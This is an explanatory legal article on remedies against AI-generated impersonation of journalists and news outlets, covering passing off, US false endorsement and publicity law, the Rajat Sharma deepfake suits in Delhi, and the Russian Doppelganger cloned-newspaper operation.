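# Legal remedies against AI impersonation of trusted institutions and news outlets

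## The legal claims, the possible defendants and the problem of deterrence

AI impersonation is the use of artificial intelligence to imitate a real person or organisation so that an audience believes the imitation is real. One person with ordinary software can now generate a newsreader's face and voice, reproduce a newspaper's layout or write an article under its masthead. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), uses the term "digital replica" for a realistic digital imitation of someone's voice or appearance, though "deepfake" is more common. People impersonate trusted institutions to promote scams, spread propaganda or attract clicks, and in each case they exploit an audience that the institution spent years building.

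Courts dealt with this kind of impersonation long before computers made it easy. In Britain and other common-law countries, a business can sue for passing off when someone misrepresents their goods or services as that business's own. In the United States, the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, allows claims for false endorsement, and nearly every state recognises a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name, image or voice. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview by the law firm Wiley Rein, treats older intellectual property law as a possible remedy for companies that outsiders impersonate with AI. Even if such a claim can succeed in court, it may not deter others from making fakes.

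An invented example helps show how the claims work. A broadcaster called Tarn Television employs a newsreader, Helen Marsh. Somebody uses AI to produce a forty-second bulletin in which Marsh appears at the Tarn news desk, under the Tarn logo, reports that an investment scheme has doubled its customers' savings, and recommends that viewers join. The maker pays a social network to show the video as an advertisement. Neither Marsh nor Tarn knew about it, the scheme does not exist, and several hundred viewers send money.

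### Passing off

The modern statement of passing off comes from a dispute over lemon juice. Reckitt & Colman sold its Jif juice in a plastic container shaped like a lemon, and an American company wanted to sell juice in a similar container in Britain. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found unanimously for Reckitt & Colman, the Law Society Gazette reported in February 1990. The judges accepted that shoppers were more likely to go by the container's shape than to read the label.

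Lord Oliver set out what a claimant must prove in that case, *Reckitt & Colman Products Ltd v Borden Inc* (1990). First, the claimant must have goodwill, meaning the power to attract customers that its business has earned, and the public must associate that goodwill with a particular name or "get-up" (the look of the product). Second, the defendant must have made a misrepresentation that leads or is likely to lead the public to believe that the defendant's goods or services are the claimant's. Third, the claimant must have suffered, or be likely to suffer, damage from that belief.

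Tarn can probably prove all of this. Viewers choose its bulletins because of the name, and its logo, desk and opening music work in the same way as the plastic lemon. The video presents itself as a Tarn bulletin. Viewers who lose their savings will trust Tarn less, and Tarn can sue before its audience shrinks, since likely damage is enough. It would not help the maker to argue that an alert viewer would have noticed the stiff lips or the odd web address, because the House of Lords held in the Jif Lemon case that it is no defence that more careful people would have seen through the deception. The maker also need not have meant any harm, because a person can commit the wrong unintentionally, according to the British business guidance *Passing off*.

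Marsh's own position is different, because the people behind the video are not competing with her. She complains that it shows her recommending something she never recommended. English judges extended passing off to this situation in *Irvine & Ors v TalkSport Ltd* (2003), a case about a doctored photograph. In 1999 a radio station that was becoming a sports channel sent promotional packs to just under 1,000 potential advertisers. A leaflet inside showed the Formula One driver Eddie Irvine, in Ferrari racing gear, pressing a radio with the station's logo to his ear. The station had lawfully bought a picture of Irvine listening to a mobile phone and replaced the phone with the radio.

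The trial judge, Mr Justice Laddie, held that a claimant in a false endorsement case must prove at least that he had a significant reputation or goodwill at the time, and that the defendant's conduct created a false message which a "not insignificant section" of the market would take to mean that he had endorsed the product. The claimant and defendant did not have to be in the same line of business. On appeal the station argued that the pack was a joke and that its recipients would have seen at once that the picture had been manipulated. The Court of Appeal thought neither point mattered, since neither had any bearing on whether Irvine had agreed to appear. One recipient, a manager at another racing team, testified that the picture was so obviously set up that he assumed there had to be a deal behind it, and that he had telephoned Irvine's manager to offer congratulations.

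Given that evidence, a small "made with AI" label may not make a fake lawful. Real presenters can license digital replicas of themselves, so a viewer may know that a computer generated the video and still believe that Marsh approved it.

*Fenty & Ors v Arcadia & Anr* (2015) clarified the limits of the claim. The singer Rihanna sued the clothing chain Topshop, which had sold about 12,000 T-shirts bearing her photograph under a licence from the photographer. The Court of Appeal repeated that English law has no "image right", so a celebrity cannot stop people from using her face merely because it is hers. Rihanna won on the particular facts. The picture looked like publicity for her recent album, Topshop had publicised her visits to its shop, and her fans regarded her as a style icon. The trial judge had found that a substantial number of those fans would buy the shirt believing that she had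 approved it.

Lord Justice Kitchin also identified two requirements for cases in which a trader puts a famous image on goods. The image must make the goods "tell a lie", and the lie must be material, meaning that it affects the decision to buy. A false impression that somebody paid a licence fee may not matter to a buyer. The fake bulletin easily meets both requirements, because viewers hand over their money on the strength of Marsh's recommendation. Goodwill is harder for her to prove. Irvine and Rihanna both earned large sums from endorsements, whereas a newsreader on a salary, perhaps with a contract that forbids advertising work, has a reputation but may have no business of her own for the fake to damage.

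A public body with nothing to sell can face the same problem, since goodwill generally depends on some commercial activity. Non-profit organisations therefore point to whatever trade they have. In a 2001 case, whose judgment is on the legal database BAILII, the British campaign group the Countryside Alliance stressed in its evidence the "significant trading activities" that paid for its lobbying. The UK Intellectual Property Office, which registers patents and trade marks, succeeded in 2015 against a company that had sent official-looking renewal "reminders" to rights owners. According to Mondaq's *An end in sight to misleading renewal notices*, the judge accepted that a government agency could have goodwill. The damage was unusual, because the Office had received every renewal fee due to it but had lost reputation. Owners thought it was doing nothing to stop the letters, as the law firm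 EIP explained in *Scammers posing as Intellectual Property Office fined £500,000* (2015). But the Office charges for its services, and an electoral commission that charges no fees would have a harder case.

### False endorsement under the Lanham Act

American federal law covers much of the same ground by statute. Section 32 of the Lanham Act, *15 U.S.C. § 1114*, protects registered trademarks. Section 43(a), *15 U.S.C. § 1125*, extends to unregistered trademarks and to false suggestions about a person's "affiliation, connection, or association" with someone else, or about the "origin, sponsorship, or approval" of goods, services or commercial activities. A claimant in Tarn's position must show that the mark is valid, that the defendant used it in commerce and that the use is likely to cause confusion.

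A mark is valid if the public recognises it as a sign of where something comes from, and a broadcaster's name and logo plainly meet that test. Whether the "use in commerce" requirement is met is less obvious. Trademark owners must use their marks in commerce to have rights in them, but *Trademark Law*, a casebook (Beebe, 2018), explains that the same words also appear in the statute's sections on liability and so limit which unauthorised users an owner can sue. Those sections also require a connection with goods or services, which is easy to show here because the fake bulletin promotes an investment. It would be harder to show if the maker had used Tarn's logo on an invented report of a coup and sold nothing, and that maker might also raise a free-speech defence.

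Likelihood of confusion depends on whether ordinary consumers would probably mistake the source or sponsorship of what they see. American courts weigh several factors, including how well known the mark is, how closely the defendant copied it and whether anyone was actually confused. Messages from viewers asking Tarn where their money had gone would be strong evidence of confusion.

Marsh can bring a claim of her own under section 43(a), with her identity in place of the mark. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, a survey of American law, notes that such claims are usually available to people who sell goods or services associated with their identity. A well-known presenter has a fair argument that she does, but a bank clerk whose face appears in a similar video would probably not succeed.

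### The right of publicity

The right of publicity suits Marsh better, because she does not have to prove that anyone was confused. It is a state-law right that dates from the early 1900s. California's common-law version, as Rothman sets it out, has four elements: the defendant used the claimant's identity, did so to the defendant's own advantage "commercially or otherwise", had no consent, and caused injury. The same rule applies whatever technology is used, whether a likeness is painted or generated. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a case brought by voice actors, a federal court allowed claims over cloned voices to go forward under New York's statute.

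States differ most on whether the use must be commercial. California has a separate statute that gives claimants better financial remedies, but it applies only to uses on products or in advertising and selling. New York also requires the use to be for advertising or trade. Tennessee's 2024 statute covers advertising and fundraising, but it also applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person had not authorised it. It also covers distributing tools whose primary purpose is to produce a particular individual's likeness or voice without authorisation.

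The fake bulletin is an advertisement, so Marsh would meet the commercial requirement in any of these states. If the same person had made a free video in which she appeared to announce a false election result, she would have a claim under Tennessee's statute and probably under California's common law, but might have none under New York's statute. This gap matters to news organisations because much of the propaganda that uses their names and faces does not sell anything.

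Even a good claim may be worth little. Rothman observes that ordinary people may find damages hard to prove, and that not every state offers statutory damages (a fixed sum awarded without proof of loss) or makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees. Alabama sets statutory damages at $5,000.

### Who can sue, and what other law leaves out

The bulletin wrongs both Marsh and Tarn, but they hold different rights. Marsh holds the right of publicity in her face and voice. Tarn, as a company, has no such right, but it owns the name and logo, which give it passing off and the main trademark claims. If the maker had put an invented presenter behind the Tarn desk, only Tarn could sue. If the maker had shown Marsh in a plain room with no logo, Tarn would have to argue that viewers associate her face with its news service, and most of the burden would fall on her. The viewers who lost their savings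 hold none of these claims, but they could sue for fraud if they could find a defendant.

Defamation, the claim for false statements that damage a reputation, covers some fakes. A video in which Marsh confesses to taking bribes would qualify. A video in which she recommends an investment is a harder case, because recommending an investment is not in itself disgraceful. Her lawyers would have to argue that viewers think less of a journalist who advertises. Tarn would face a similar argument about what the video implies.

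Copyright protects recordings, photographs and scripts. If the maker altered a real Tarn bulletin, Tarn could sue over the footage. But a model can generate a new scene that copies no existing recording, and nobody can own copyright in a human face. Copyright can also work against the person pictured. TalkSport bought its photograph of Irvine from an agency, and Topshop had the photographer's licence, so neither had infringed copyright. In the United States, Rothman warns, copyright law sometimes overrides a state publicity claim when the owner of a recording authorises its reuse.

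### The possible defendants and the remedies

Marsh and Tarn have three possible defendants. The maker of the video has direct liability, which means responsibility for one's own wrongful act, but is also the hardest to find. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unidentified defendant as "John Doe" and try to identify them afterwards.

The platform that carried the advertisement is easy to find and can afford to pay damages, but it did not make the video. In the United States, it can also invoke Section 230, a statute that generally shields online services from liability for what others post. The statute has an exception for intellectual property law, but American appeals courts disagree about whether this includes the right of publicity.

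The model developer built the software that generated Marsh's face. It is also easy to identify, but it is further from the harm because it may never have seen the video. Unless a court treats the output as the developer's own act, the claimant needs secondary liability, which is responsibility for somebody else's wrong. This usually requires showing that the developer induced the wrong or knowingly helped with it.

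A court can grant an injunction, an order to stop, against any of them. The order can be narrow, as in Topshop's case, where the shop could still sell the Rihanna T-shirt as long as it clearly told customers that she had not approved it. A court can also award damages for the claimant's loss. In Irvine's case the trial judge set these at £2,000, and the Court of Appeal raised them to £25,000 because the station would in all probability have had to pay at least that much to use his endorsement lawfully. If the loss is hard to measure, an account of profits can help, because it is based on the defendant's gains instead. Finally, a court can order a web host, a payment company or an advertising platform to disclose who its customer is, and a claim against an unknown maker usually begins with such an order.

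### A simple model of deterrence

Someone who is thinking of making a fake bulletin for money can compare what it will earn with what the law is likely to cost. A rough estimate of that cost is

expected legal cost = chance of being identified × chance of judgment × chance of collecting × sum awarded

where each chance assumes that the step before it has happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a claimant has a 5% chance of identifying the maker, an 80% chance of then winning, a 30% chance of then collecting, and an award of $200,000. The expected cost is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.3 × $200,000 = $2,400. A video that brings in $20,000 leaves its maker $17,600 ahead on average, before production costs. The maker also has a 98.8% chance of paying nothing at all.

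Changing one figure at a time shows what weakens deterrence. In the last row, the defendant is a platform instead of the maker. A claimant can always find the platform, and it can always pay, but the claim is much less likely to succeed. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Identified | Judgment | Collected | Sum | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | $200,000 | $2,400 |
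| Victory certain once the maker is found | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.3 | $200,000 | $3,000 |
| Award doubled | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | $400,000 | $4,800 |
| Half of makers identified | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | $200,000 | $24,000 |
| Claim against a platform | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | $200,000 | $40,000 |

Clearer legal rules mostly improve the chance of judgment, which is already high in this example, so better identification could make a much bigger difference. How courts calculate damages also matters. If a maker who loses pays only the fee an honest advertiser would have paid, as in Irvine's case, and most makers never pay, taking an endorsement is cheaper on average than buying it.

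The Intellectual Property Office's case is a real example to compare with these numbers. The Office knew who was sending the reminders, a company in the Seychelles and its Swedish owner, and neither defended the case, so the first two chances were close to certain. The company had made a gross profit of at least £1.1 million. The court could award no more than £500,000, so the defendants would have kept about £600,000 even if they had paid in full, and Mondaq doubted that the Office would ever collect. EIP called the decision "an excellent deterrent", but Mondaq expected the practice to continue, and these figures support Mondaq's view.

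The model omits criminal penalties and assigns no value to an injunction, although a fast one can matter more than damages. If the fake bulletin earns $2,000 a day and a court order removes it after two days instead of ten, the maker loses $16,000, or less if the maker can upload the video again from a new account. The model is also of little use for governments that pay for propaganda, since they do not measure its success in money.

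It also assumes that somebody sues. On the starting figures, a claimant can expect to recover $2,400 from the maker, which would not cover the first weeks of a lawyer's time. Tarn might sue anyway to protect its reputation. Marsh, who would be paying her own lawyer, has much less reason to sue unless she can bring her claim against a company she can find and that can pay.

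## Rajat Sharma and India TV: a journalist and his channel sue over deepfakes

Rajat Sharma and India TV are in much the same position as the invented Helen Marsh and Tarn Television, except that Sharma also runs the channel. He is the founder, chairman and editor-in-chief of the company behind the news channel India TV, and presents its daily prime-time programme. In December 2024 he and the company came before the Delhi High Court with a complaint about videos on Facebook.

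Sharma and India TV alleged that eight defendants had used AI to alter Sharma's image and voice, according to the first order in the case, the Delhi High Court's *Rajat Sharma & Anr. versus Tamara Doc & Ors* (2024). In some videos, they said, he appeared to promote drugs for diabetes, prostatitis or joint pain that were supposedly the work of eminent doctors or certified by the government. In others he appeared to give health tips alongside the actor Amitabh Bachchan and the doctor Naresh Trehan. No trial has tested these allegations, but nobody has denied them.

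### What the journalist and the channel claimed

Sharma sued for infringement of his personality rights, the Indian counterpart of the right of publicity. According to his lawyer, the claimant must be well known enough to have an enforceable right, and viewers must be able to identify him in the offending material. India TV sued over its registered trademarks, including its name, and its copyright in programme footage that the deepfake makers had reused. The suit also alleged misappropriation of goodwill and unfair trade practices.

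It made practical sense for Sharma and India TV to sue together. Someone who leaves the India TV logo out of a deepfake still has to use Sharma's face for the fraud to work. Generating a new scene avoids the copyright claim, but the maker will probably want the logo to make the video convincing.

Sharma's lawyer also addressed a problem that Marsh would face in England, where a newsreader who never sells endorsements may struggle to prove goodwill of her own. He argued that other celebrities lend their names to lifestyle and luxury goods, but the public expects a journalist to be trustworthy, so a false endorsement of a medicine does more harm to the journalist and to the viewers who believe it. Delhi judges had already protected Sharma's name in 2019 and his name and photograph in May 2024, as the Delhi High Court (2024) noted in a separate case that he brought against politicians and social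 media companies.

### Three orders in twenty months

Justice Amit Bansal granted an interim injunction on 18 December 2024 without hearing the people it restrained. Because the plaintiffs wanted urgent relief, he granted their request not to notify the eight account holders beforehand. Meta, which owns Facebook, and two government departments had received notice but sent no lawyer.

Before granting an interim injunction, an Indian judge asks whether the plaintiff has a prima facie case (one that looks sound before the other side has answered), which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and whether the plaintiff faces harm that money could not repair. Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court found for Sharma and India TV on all three points in a single short paragraph. The court then ordered Meta to take down eleven listed links immediately and to hand over the names, addresses, emails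 and phone numbers it held for the account holders. The injunction also covered anyone the plaintiffs later discovered and named in a sworn statement.

More fakes appeared, this time on YouTube. On 30 October 2025, Sharma and India TV complained to Google, YouTube's owner, about four channels that they said were using his face and voice to spread false political news. One also attributed commentary on gold and silver prices to him and tagged products for viewers to buy. When the case returned to court on 7 November, Google had closed two of the channels and was still reviewing the others.

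Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora (2025), in *Rajat Sharma & Anr vs Tamara Doc & Ors*, gave Google 36 hours from the order's publication to take down the remaining two channels. She relied on the plaintiffs' documents and Sharma's sworn statement that the videos were doctored. Google also had one week to disclose its subscriber information, IP logs (records of the internet addresses used to access an account) and data on the channels' earnings. According to Outlook India's *Delhi High Court Orders Google to Remove YouTube Channels Hosting Deepfake Videos*, she remarked that platforms should act promptly when a person says a video is a deepfake, instead of waiting for lengthy legal proceedings.

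The plaintiffs also wanted Google to block repeat uploads. Justice Arora told the two sides to meet and told Google to "make an endeavour" to remove identical content, but she let Google come back with evidence if the technology could not do it. Even a perfect filter for identical content would have limited value, because a deepfake maker can generate the same message with a new script and background in minutes.

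Justice Jyoti Singh made the injunction permanent on 24 August 2026. Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes*, reported that the defendants had received the court papers but filed no defence, and that a court official closed their right to file one in July 2026. An Indian court can then give judgment on the plaintiff's documents alone. The ruling is a weak guide to how a contested case would go, because no defendant argued that a video was parody, that it was genuine, or that personality rights should not reach political commentary.

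The defendants could receive court papers without anyone knowing who they are. The 2024 order allowed service by "all permissible modes, including e-mail", so an email to the address linked to an account could be enough.

The Siasat Daily's *Delhi HC protects personality rights of journalist Rajat Sharma* (2026), a news agency report of the final order, mentions neither damages nor the tracing of anyone behind the accounts. There is no sign elsewhere that the plaintiffs have collected money. In terms of the deterrence model, a judgment was close to certain, but the sum awarded was apparently zero. The makers lost their accounts and any future earnings from them.

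Other Indian cases have followed the same course. Anjana Om Kashyap, an anchor on the news channel Aaj Tak, and its owner, TV Today, sued over a YouTube channel whose name was a misspelling of hers. In June 2025 the court gave Google 48 hours to remove the YouTube channel, two weeks to disclose the subscriber's details and four weeks to disclose the channel's revenue (Patel, 2025, *Google ordered to remove deceptive YouTube channel exploiting personality rights in India*). The channel's creator never appeared in court, and the judge made the injunction permanent (Chatterjee, *Delhi High Court makes injunction permanent in Anjana Om Kashyap deepfake case*).

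The heart surgeon Devi Prasad Shetty and his hospital company sued over Facebook pages and YouTube channels in 2024. When *Dr Devi Prasad Shetty & Anr vs Medicine Me & Ors* (2026) came before the Delhi High Court for a final decision that October, their lawyer said that they were not seeking damages or costs at that stage and that the judge could therefore dispose of the suit. A claimant might make that choice because proving a loss takes time and money, and an award against a Facebook page with no known owner is worth nothing.

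### The sixty-hour duty on Meta and Google

The part of Justice Singh's order most likely to matter in practice lets Sharma and India TV send new links directly to Meta or Google, without a fresh court application for every clip. The company must acknowledge the complaint within 24 hours and act within a further 36. The earlier orders also let the plaintiffs report new fakes directly, but set no deadline for dealing with those reports.

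The companies examine each complaint independently under their own policies, Thyagarajan reported, and Sharma can return to court if they do nothing. That review protects people who post genuine footage or satire, but it also means the order does not guarantee removal. In the United States, platform immunity could prevent such a duty altogether.

The two deadlines together allow a platform sixty hours, which is a long time on social media. Jürgen Pfeffer and colleagues estimated in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023) that a typical Twitter post received half of its total views within about 80 minutes, and sixty hours is 45 times as long. The sixty hours also begin only when Sharma's staff report a clip, which may have been online for days by then.

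But posts on Twitter are probably a poor guide to the videos in this case. People find YouTube videos through searches and recommendations for months, and an advertisement keeps reaching new viewers for as long as somebody pays for it. If the invented Tarn bulletin earns $2,000 a day, it will earn $5,000 in the sixty hours. Google was still reviewing two of the four channels eight days after Sharma complained, and at the same rate the bulletin would earn $16,000 in that time. So the deadline can reduce the profits of a medical or investment fraud that runs for weeks, but it offers very little protection against a false political report that succeeds if people believe it for one evening.

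### How a claimant unmasks an unknown defendant

Sharma's case combined a suit against account holders with orders requiring the platforms to identify them. Most legal systems have some version of these orders, though they differ on what a claimant must show to get one.

In India, a plaintiff who cannot identify the defendants sues "Ashok Kumar", the local equivalent of John Doe. Indian courts adopted the practice in 2002, when a sports broadcaster wanted to stop unlicensed cable operators from showing the football World Cup but could not list them all in advance. A plaintiff can now sue "unknown entities" for trademark infringement, passing off and misuse of personality rights, as in a case that the Delhi High Court (2025) registered late that year. The platforms disclose what they know about the accounts, and the plaintiff then adds the real names to the list of parties. In one such suit,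 the Delhi High Court gave X and Meta fifteen days to provide details of eight defendants, with the summonses to follow. In another, *Neeraj Joshi versus John Doe/Ashok Kumar and Ors* (2026), a judge of the same court excused the plaintiff from supplying full addresses for two defendants.

Under English law, someone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, may have a duty to tell the victim who did it. Courts enforce this duty with an order named after *Norwich Pharmacal Co v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (1973). Norwich Pharmacal owned a patent on a chemical used in animal feed, and official trade figures showed that other firms were importing it without permission. The customs service knew who the importers were but refused to say, and the House of Lords ordered it to name them.

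To get this order, a claimant must show that someone has arguably committed a wrong, that the claimant needs the information to take action, and that the respondent was involved and can probably supply it. The judge also considers whether disclosure would be proportionate, and the claimant normally pays the respondent's costs. Tarn could apply for an order against the social network that sold the advertising space without accusing it of wrongdoing. Since October 2022, English procedural rules have let courts approve such applications against companies abroad, which matters because most large platforms are American.

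In an American John Doe suit, the claimant asks the judge for permission to send the platform a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The Constitution protects anonymous speech, so courts often examine the claim before they allow it. The best-known test comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), in which a software company wanted to identify someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court held that the claimant must

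1. try to notify the anonymous speaker and allow time for a response;
2. identify the exact statements it complains about;
3. produce evidence for each element of its claim; and
4. persuade the judge that the strength of the case and the need for the name outweigh the speaker's right to remain anonymous.

The company failed because it had not shown that the messages harmed it. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court adopted a simpler version that keeps the notice and evidence requirements but drops the final weighing.

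Judges tend to require less from claimants in trademark cases. In *Columbia Insurance Co. v. Seescandy.com* (1999), a dispute over web addresses that copied a sweet maker's name, a federal court in California required the claimant to show that it was looking for a real person or company, that it had already tried to find them, and that its claim could survive a motion to dismiss (an early request to throw the case out).

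Sharma could probably have satisfied any of these American tests over the diabetes advertisements, since fraudulent advertising has little claim to protection, but he might have had more trouble with the political channels. A judge applying *Dendrite* would have wanted evidence about each clip and would have let the channels' owners object, under a pseudonym if they wished. Sharma's sworn statement that the videos were doctored would have helped, but the judge would still have had to consider whether they were satire. The Delhi judge in 2024 ordered Meta to disclose the account holders' details before any of them had a chance to object. His colleague's order to Google the next year came within about a week of the complaint.

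### Where the trail ends

A disclosure order can only yield the information a platform has. The name on an account is whatever the user typed when opening it, and the email address may come from a free service that didn't verify the user's identity either. An IP address leads to an internet provider, which may require a separate court order before it names a customer. If the deepfake's maker used a virtual private network, a service that relays traffic through its own computers, the address leads to that service instead, which may be in another country and keep no records.

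The lists of defendants in Indian judgments give some idea of how often this happens. Three Facebook pages in the Shetty case, including "QDD - Milano Nightlife TV", are listed with a person's name and the words "ADDRESS: N/A", almost two years after the Delhi High Court made its first order. The same court's *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), brought by an Indian cricketer, lists seven Facebook and Instagram accounts at the address of Meta's own office near Delhi. It also lists several shops with street addresses, and lawyers came to court for one of them, Your Jersey. Unlike a shop that wants to keep trading, an anonymous account usually has no reason to answer a lawsuit.

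Payment records are more promising, because a channel that earns a share of YouTube's advertising revenue needs an account to receive it, and a Facebook advertiser has to pay for its ads. Justice Arora's order for monetisation data may therefore be more useful than the order for subscriber details, although a maker can still use a stolen card or somebody else's bank account. The order doesn't help against a political operation that neither earns revenue nor buys advertising, since it leaves no payment records. Copied newspaper websites raise the separate question of who registered the domain name.

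Even if the records lead to a person, that person may live abroad. A Delhi court can order Google to act because Google does business in India and sends lawyers to its hearings. The court has no comparable power over a web host or fraudster in a country where neither the court nor the plaintiff has a presence. The plaintiff would have to ask a foreign court for help and then need that country's courts to enforce any award.

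### Orders made in the defendant's absence

An ex parte order is one a judge makes after hearing only one side. The case for such orders is strongest in a fraud like the one Sharma complained of, because warning the videos' makers would give them time to move their money and open new accounts, and viewers might buy a useless medicine in the meantime. But the judge has to rely on the complaining side to describe the facts fairly, and no one in court has a reason to point out that a video was meant as a joke.

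"Schedule A" litigation in the United States is an extreme version of this. A brand sues dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once, listing them in an attachment to the complaint, and often asks the judge to keep the list secret and freeze the sellers' accounts before they learn of the case. Eric Goldman, an American law professor, argued in *A SAD Scheme of Abusive Intellectual Property Litigation* (2023) that this denies sellers basic procedural protections. Judges have little chance to consider each seller separately, and a small business with frozen funds may settle even if it did nothing wrong.

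Kiel James Patrick, a clothing and accessories company, sued a group of online sellers in federal court in Rhode Island for false advertising and for misrepresenting the origin of goods, and won a temporary restraining order against them. On 7 October 2026 the court dissolved the order for the defendants who had appeared to contest it. The case did not involve deepfakes, but it is a reason for caution about any unopposed injunction, including Sharma's, because the claim behind it might have failed if someone had contested it.

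Some defendants in India do appear in court, and their cases are less clear-cut than a fake cure for diabetes. In October 2025 a lawyer for the forty-third defendant in one personality-rights suit told the Delhi High Court (2025) that his client had obeyed an interim order and removed a post. He said the post was satire and asked the court not to have his client's identity disclosed. With the post already removed, the defendant had only anonymity left to protect. A *Dendrite* hearing would have taken place before any disclosure.

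Getting an order lifted can be hard even for a defendant with good lawyers. In April, a Delhi civil judge restricted press coverage of an alleged bank fraud, in a case that did not involve deepfakes. A journalist appealed, and a district court sent her back to the same judge. Google argued that the claimant had suppressed important facts and left out necessary parties, and Meta called the order too broad and impractical to implement. The court still confirmed the order, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi court refuses to lift ban on media reports*.

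Delhi judges, though, have become more careful in personality-rights cases, and Hindustan Times' *From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (2026) describes their approach as increasingly narrow. One order from September 2026 separates commercial exploitation and sexually vulgar material from satire, caricature and parody, which the Delhi High Court (2026) said may have free-speech protection. The politician Raghav Chadha asked for wide-ranging orders against AI-generated videos of himself, many of which appeared after he changed parties. The court ordered the removal of six explicit or vulgar posts but refused to ban AI-generated political criticism, according to RawLaw's *Delhi High Court Declines to Ban AI-Generated Political Criticism of Raghav Chadha*. It is hard to know how the court would have treated the political videos of Sharma under this approach without viewing them, since a doctored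 clip that viewers take for a real India TV broadcast is different from a caricature.

Judges can also order the removal of content without immediately restraining the people behind it. Srivastava reported in *Delhi High Court issues summons in Abhishek Sharma's personality rights suit* that in July 2026 the court ordered the removal of offending material in the cricketer's case, but would not grant an interim injunction against newly added defendants until they had received a summons. Rajat Sharma's 2024 injunction had no such limit and applied in advance to people he had not yet found.

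## Doppelganger: copied newspaper websites run from Russia

A newspaper whose whole website is copied has a harder job than Rajat Sharma, who could ask Google and Meta to close the accounts that used his face. The copy has its own internet address, and no single platform controls it. The best-documented example is Doppelganger, a Russian operation that since 2022 has published propaganda on imitations of Le Monde, Der Spiegel, Süddeutsche Zeitung, The Washington Post and many other outlets. Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues exposed and named it in September 2022 for EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research organisation. By then the operators had cloned the websites of at least 17 media outlets, including Bild and The Guardian, and bought dozens of lookalike addresses.

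### How the copies worked

The operators usually kept the newspaper's name in the address and changed the ending. Le Monde's real address ends in .fr, but one copy used .ltd. Sometimes they added or swapped a letter instead, as in "spiegelr".

In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent described a copy of The Washington Post's website. It had the newspaper's layout, logo and slogan, and its menu links led to the real site. The articles carried the name and photograph of a real Post journalist, but the agent could not find those articles on the newspaper's own site. One, headlined "White House Miscalculated: Conflict with Ukraine Strengthens Russia", urged the Biden administration to make peace and move on.

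Anyone who typed in only the domain name of a copied site generally got a blank page or an error message. The fake articles opened only through their full links, and search engines generally did not index them. A registrar's employee who checked a complaint by visiting the domain might therefore have seen nothing wrong.

Readers reached the copied sites through social media. Fake accounts posing as Americans, Germans or French people posted links in comments, and the operators also bought advertisements. One internal plan called for 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany combined. The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign digital interference, counted more than 160 Facebook pages and 600 sponsored posts between February and July 2023. Media Freedom Rapid Response (2024), a European press-freedom consortium, complained that platforms did too little even when someone reported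 a fake site to them.

### The part that AI played

Copying a web page does not require AI, and the fake sites reused the source code of the real ones, according to VIGINUM. AI helped with other parts of the operation. Records from Meta suggested that advertisements attacking American politicians used AI-generated images and videos. Records from OpenAI showed that people linked to the operation had bought accounts for ChatGPT and similar tools and used them to write and edit articles and comments.

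The OpenAI accounts were linked mainly to news brands the operators had invented, especially Reliable Recent News. Evidence suggests the operators used more traditional methods for the copied newspapers. The FBI obtained at least 27 invoices for translation work, and file names on one matched headlines on the copies of The Washington Post and Fox News. AI probably made the propaganda cheaper to produce, but the copied masthead misled any readers who thought it came from the Post.

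### The seizure of 32 domains

On 4 September 2024, federal prosecutors in Philadelphia announced that they were seizing 32 of the operation's domains (internet addresses). A judge can issue a seizure warrant on "probable cause", a much lower standard than proof at trial, and does not have to hear from the owner first. The claims in the affidavit supporting the seizure are therefore allegations, although many are based on the operators' own documents.

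The FBI agent alleged that two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura, ran the copied newspapers, while ANO Dialog ran the invented brands. All three allegedly answered to Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy chief of staff to President Putin. The main evidence for his role was a set of notes that SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, took at meetings of Putin's administration.

Prosecutors relied mainly on a money-laundering theory, which has four steps:

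1. The US Treasury had sanctioned Kiriyenko in 2021, and Gambashidze, SDA and Structura in March 2024. American companies may not provide services to sanctioned people without a licence, and none of these people had one.
2. Leasing out a domain is a service. The operators used false names to lease domains from American companies such as GoDaddy and Namecheap, and so caused those companies to violate the sanctions without knowing it.
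3. Under American law, sending money into the country in order to promote certain crimes is money laundering, even if the money itself is clean. Sanctions violations are on the list of crimes. The operators had paid in cryptocurrency that the FBI traced to an account used from Russia, or with cards belonging to an American company with staff there.
4. The government can confiscate property involved in money laundering, and in this case the property was the domains.

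This theory does not depend on what a website publishes or whose logo it displays, so it worked equally well against a copy of Der Spiegel and an invented brand. It depended heavily on Kiriyenko, who before 2024 was the only person in the alleged chain of command under American sanctions. CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* reports that 24 of the 32 domains were created before that year.

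The second theory relied on criminal trademark law, which prosecutors more often use against fake handbags or medicines. The statute punishes anyone who intentionally traffics in goods or services and knowingly uses a counterfeit mark on them. A mark is counterfeit if it is spurious, identical to or "substantially indistinguishable" from a mark registered and in use in the United States, used on the kind of goods or services the registration covers, and likely to deceive. The Washington Post has registered its name, its stylised masthead and the slogan "Democracy Dies in Darkness". Under the prosecutors' theory, a website that puts that masthead above invented news is supplying a counterfeit news service. The agent added that the domain names themselves infringed the trademarks because they contained them.

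Prosecutors applied this theory to only four of the 32 domains. Those four imitated The Washington Post, Fox News (twice) and the Jewish news site Forward, and none had an American registrar (the company that leases out an address) or registry (the organisation that manages all addresses with a given ending). A theory based on payments into the United States was probably weaker for them, which may be why prosecutors added this one.

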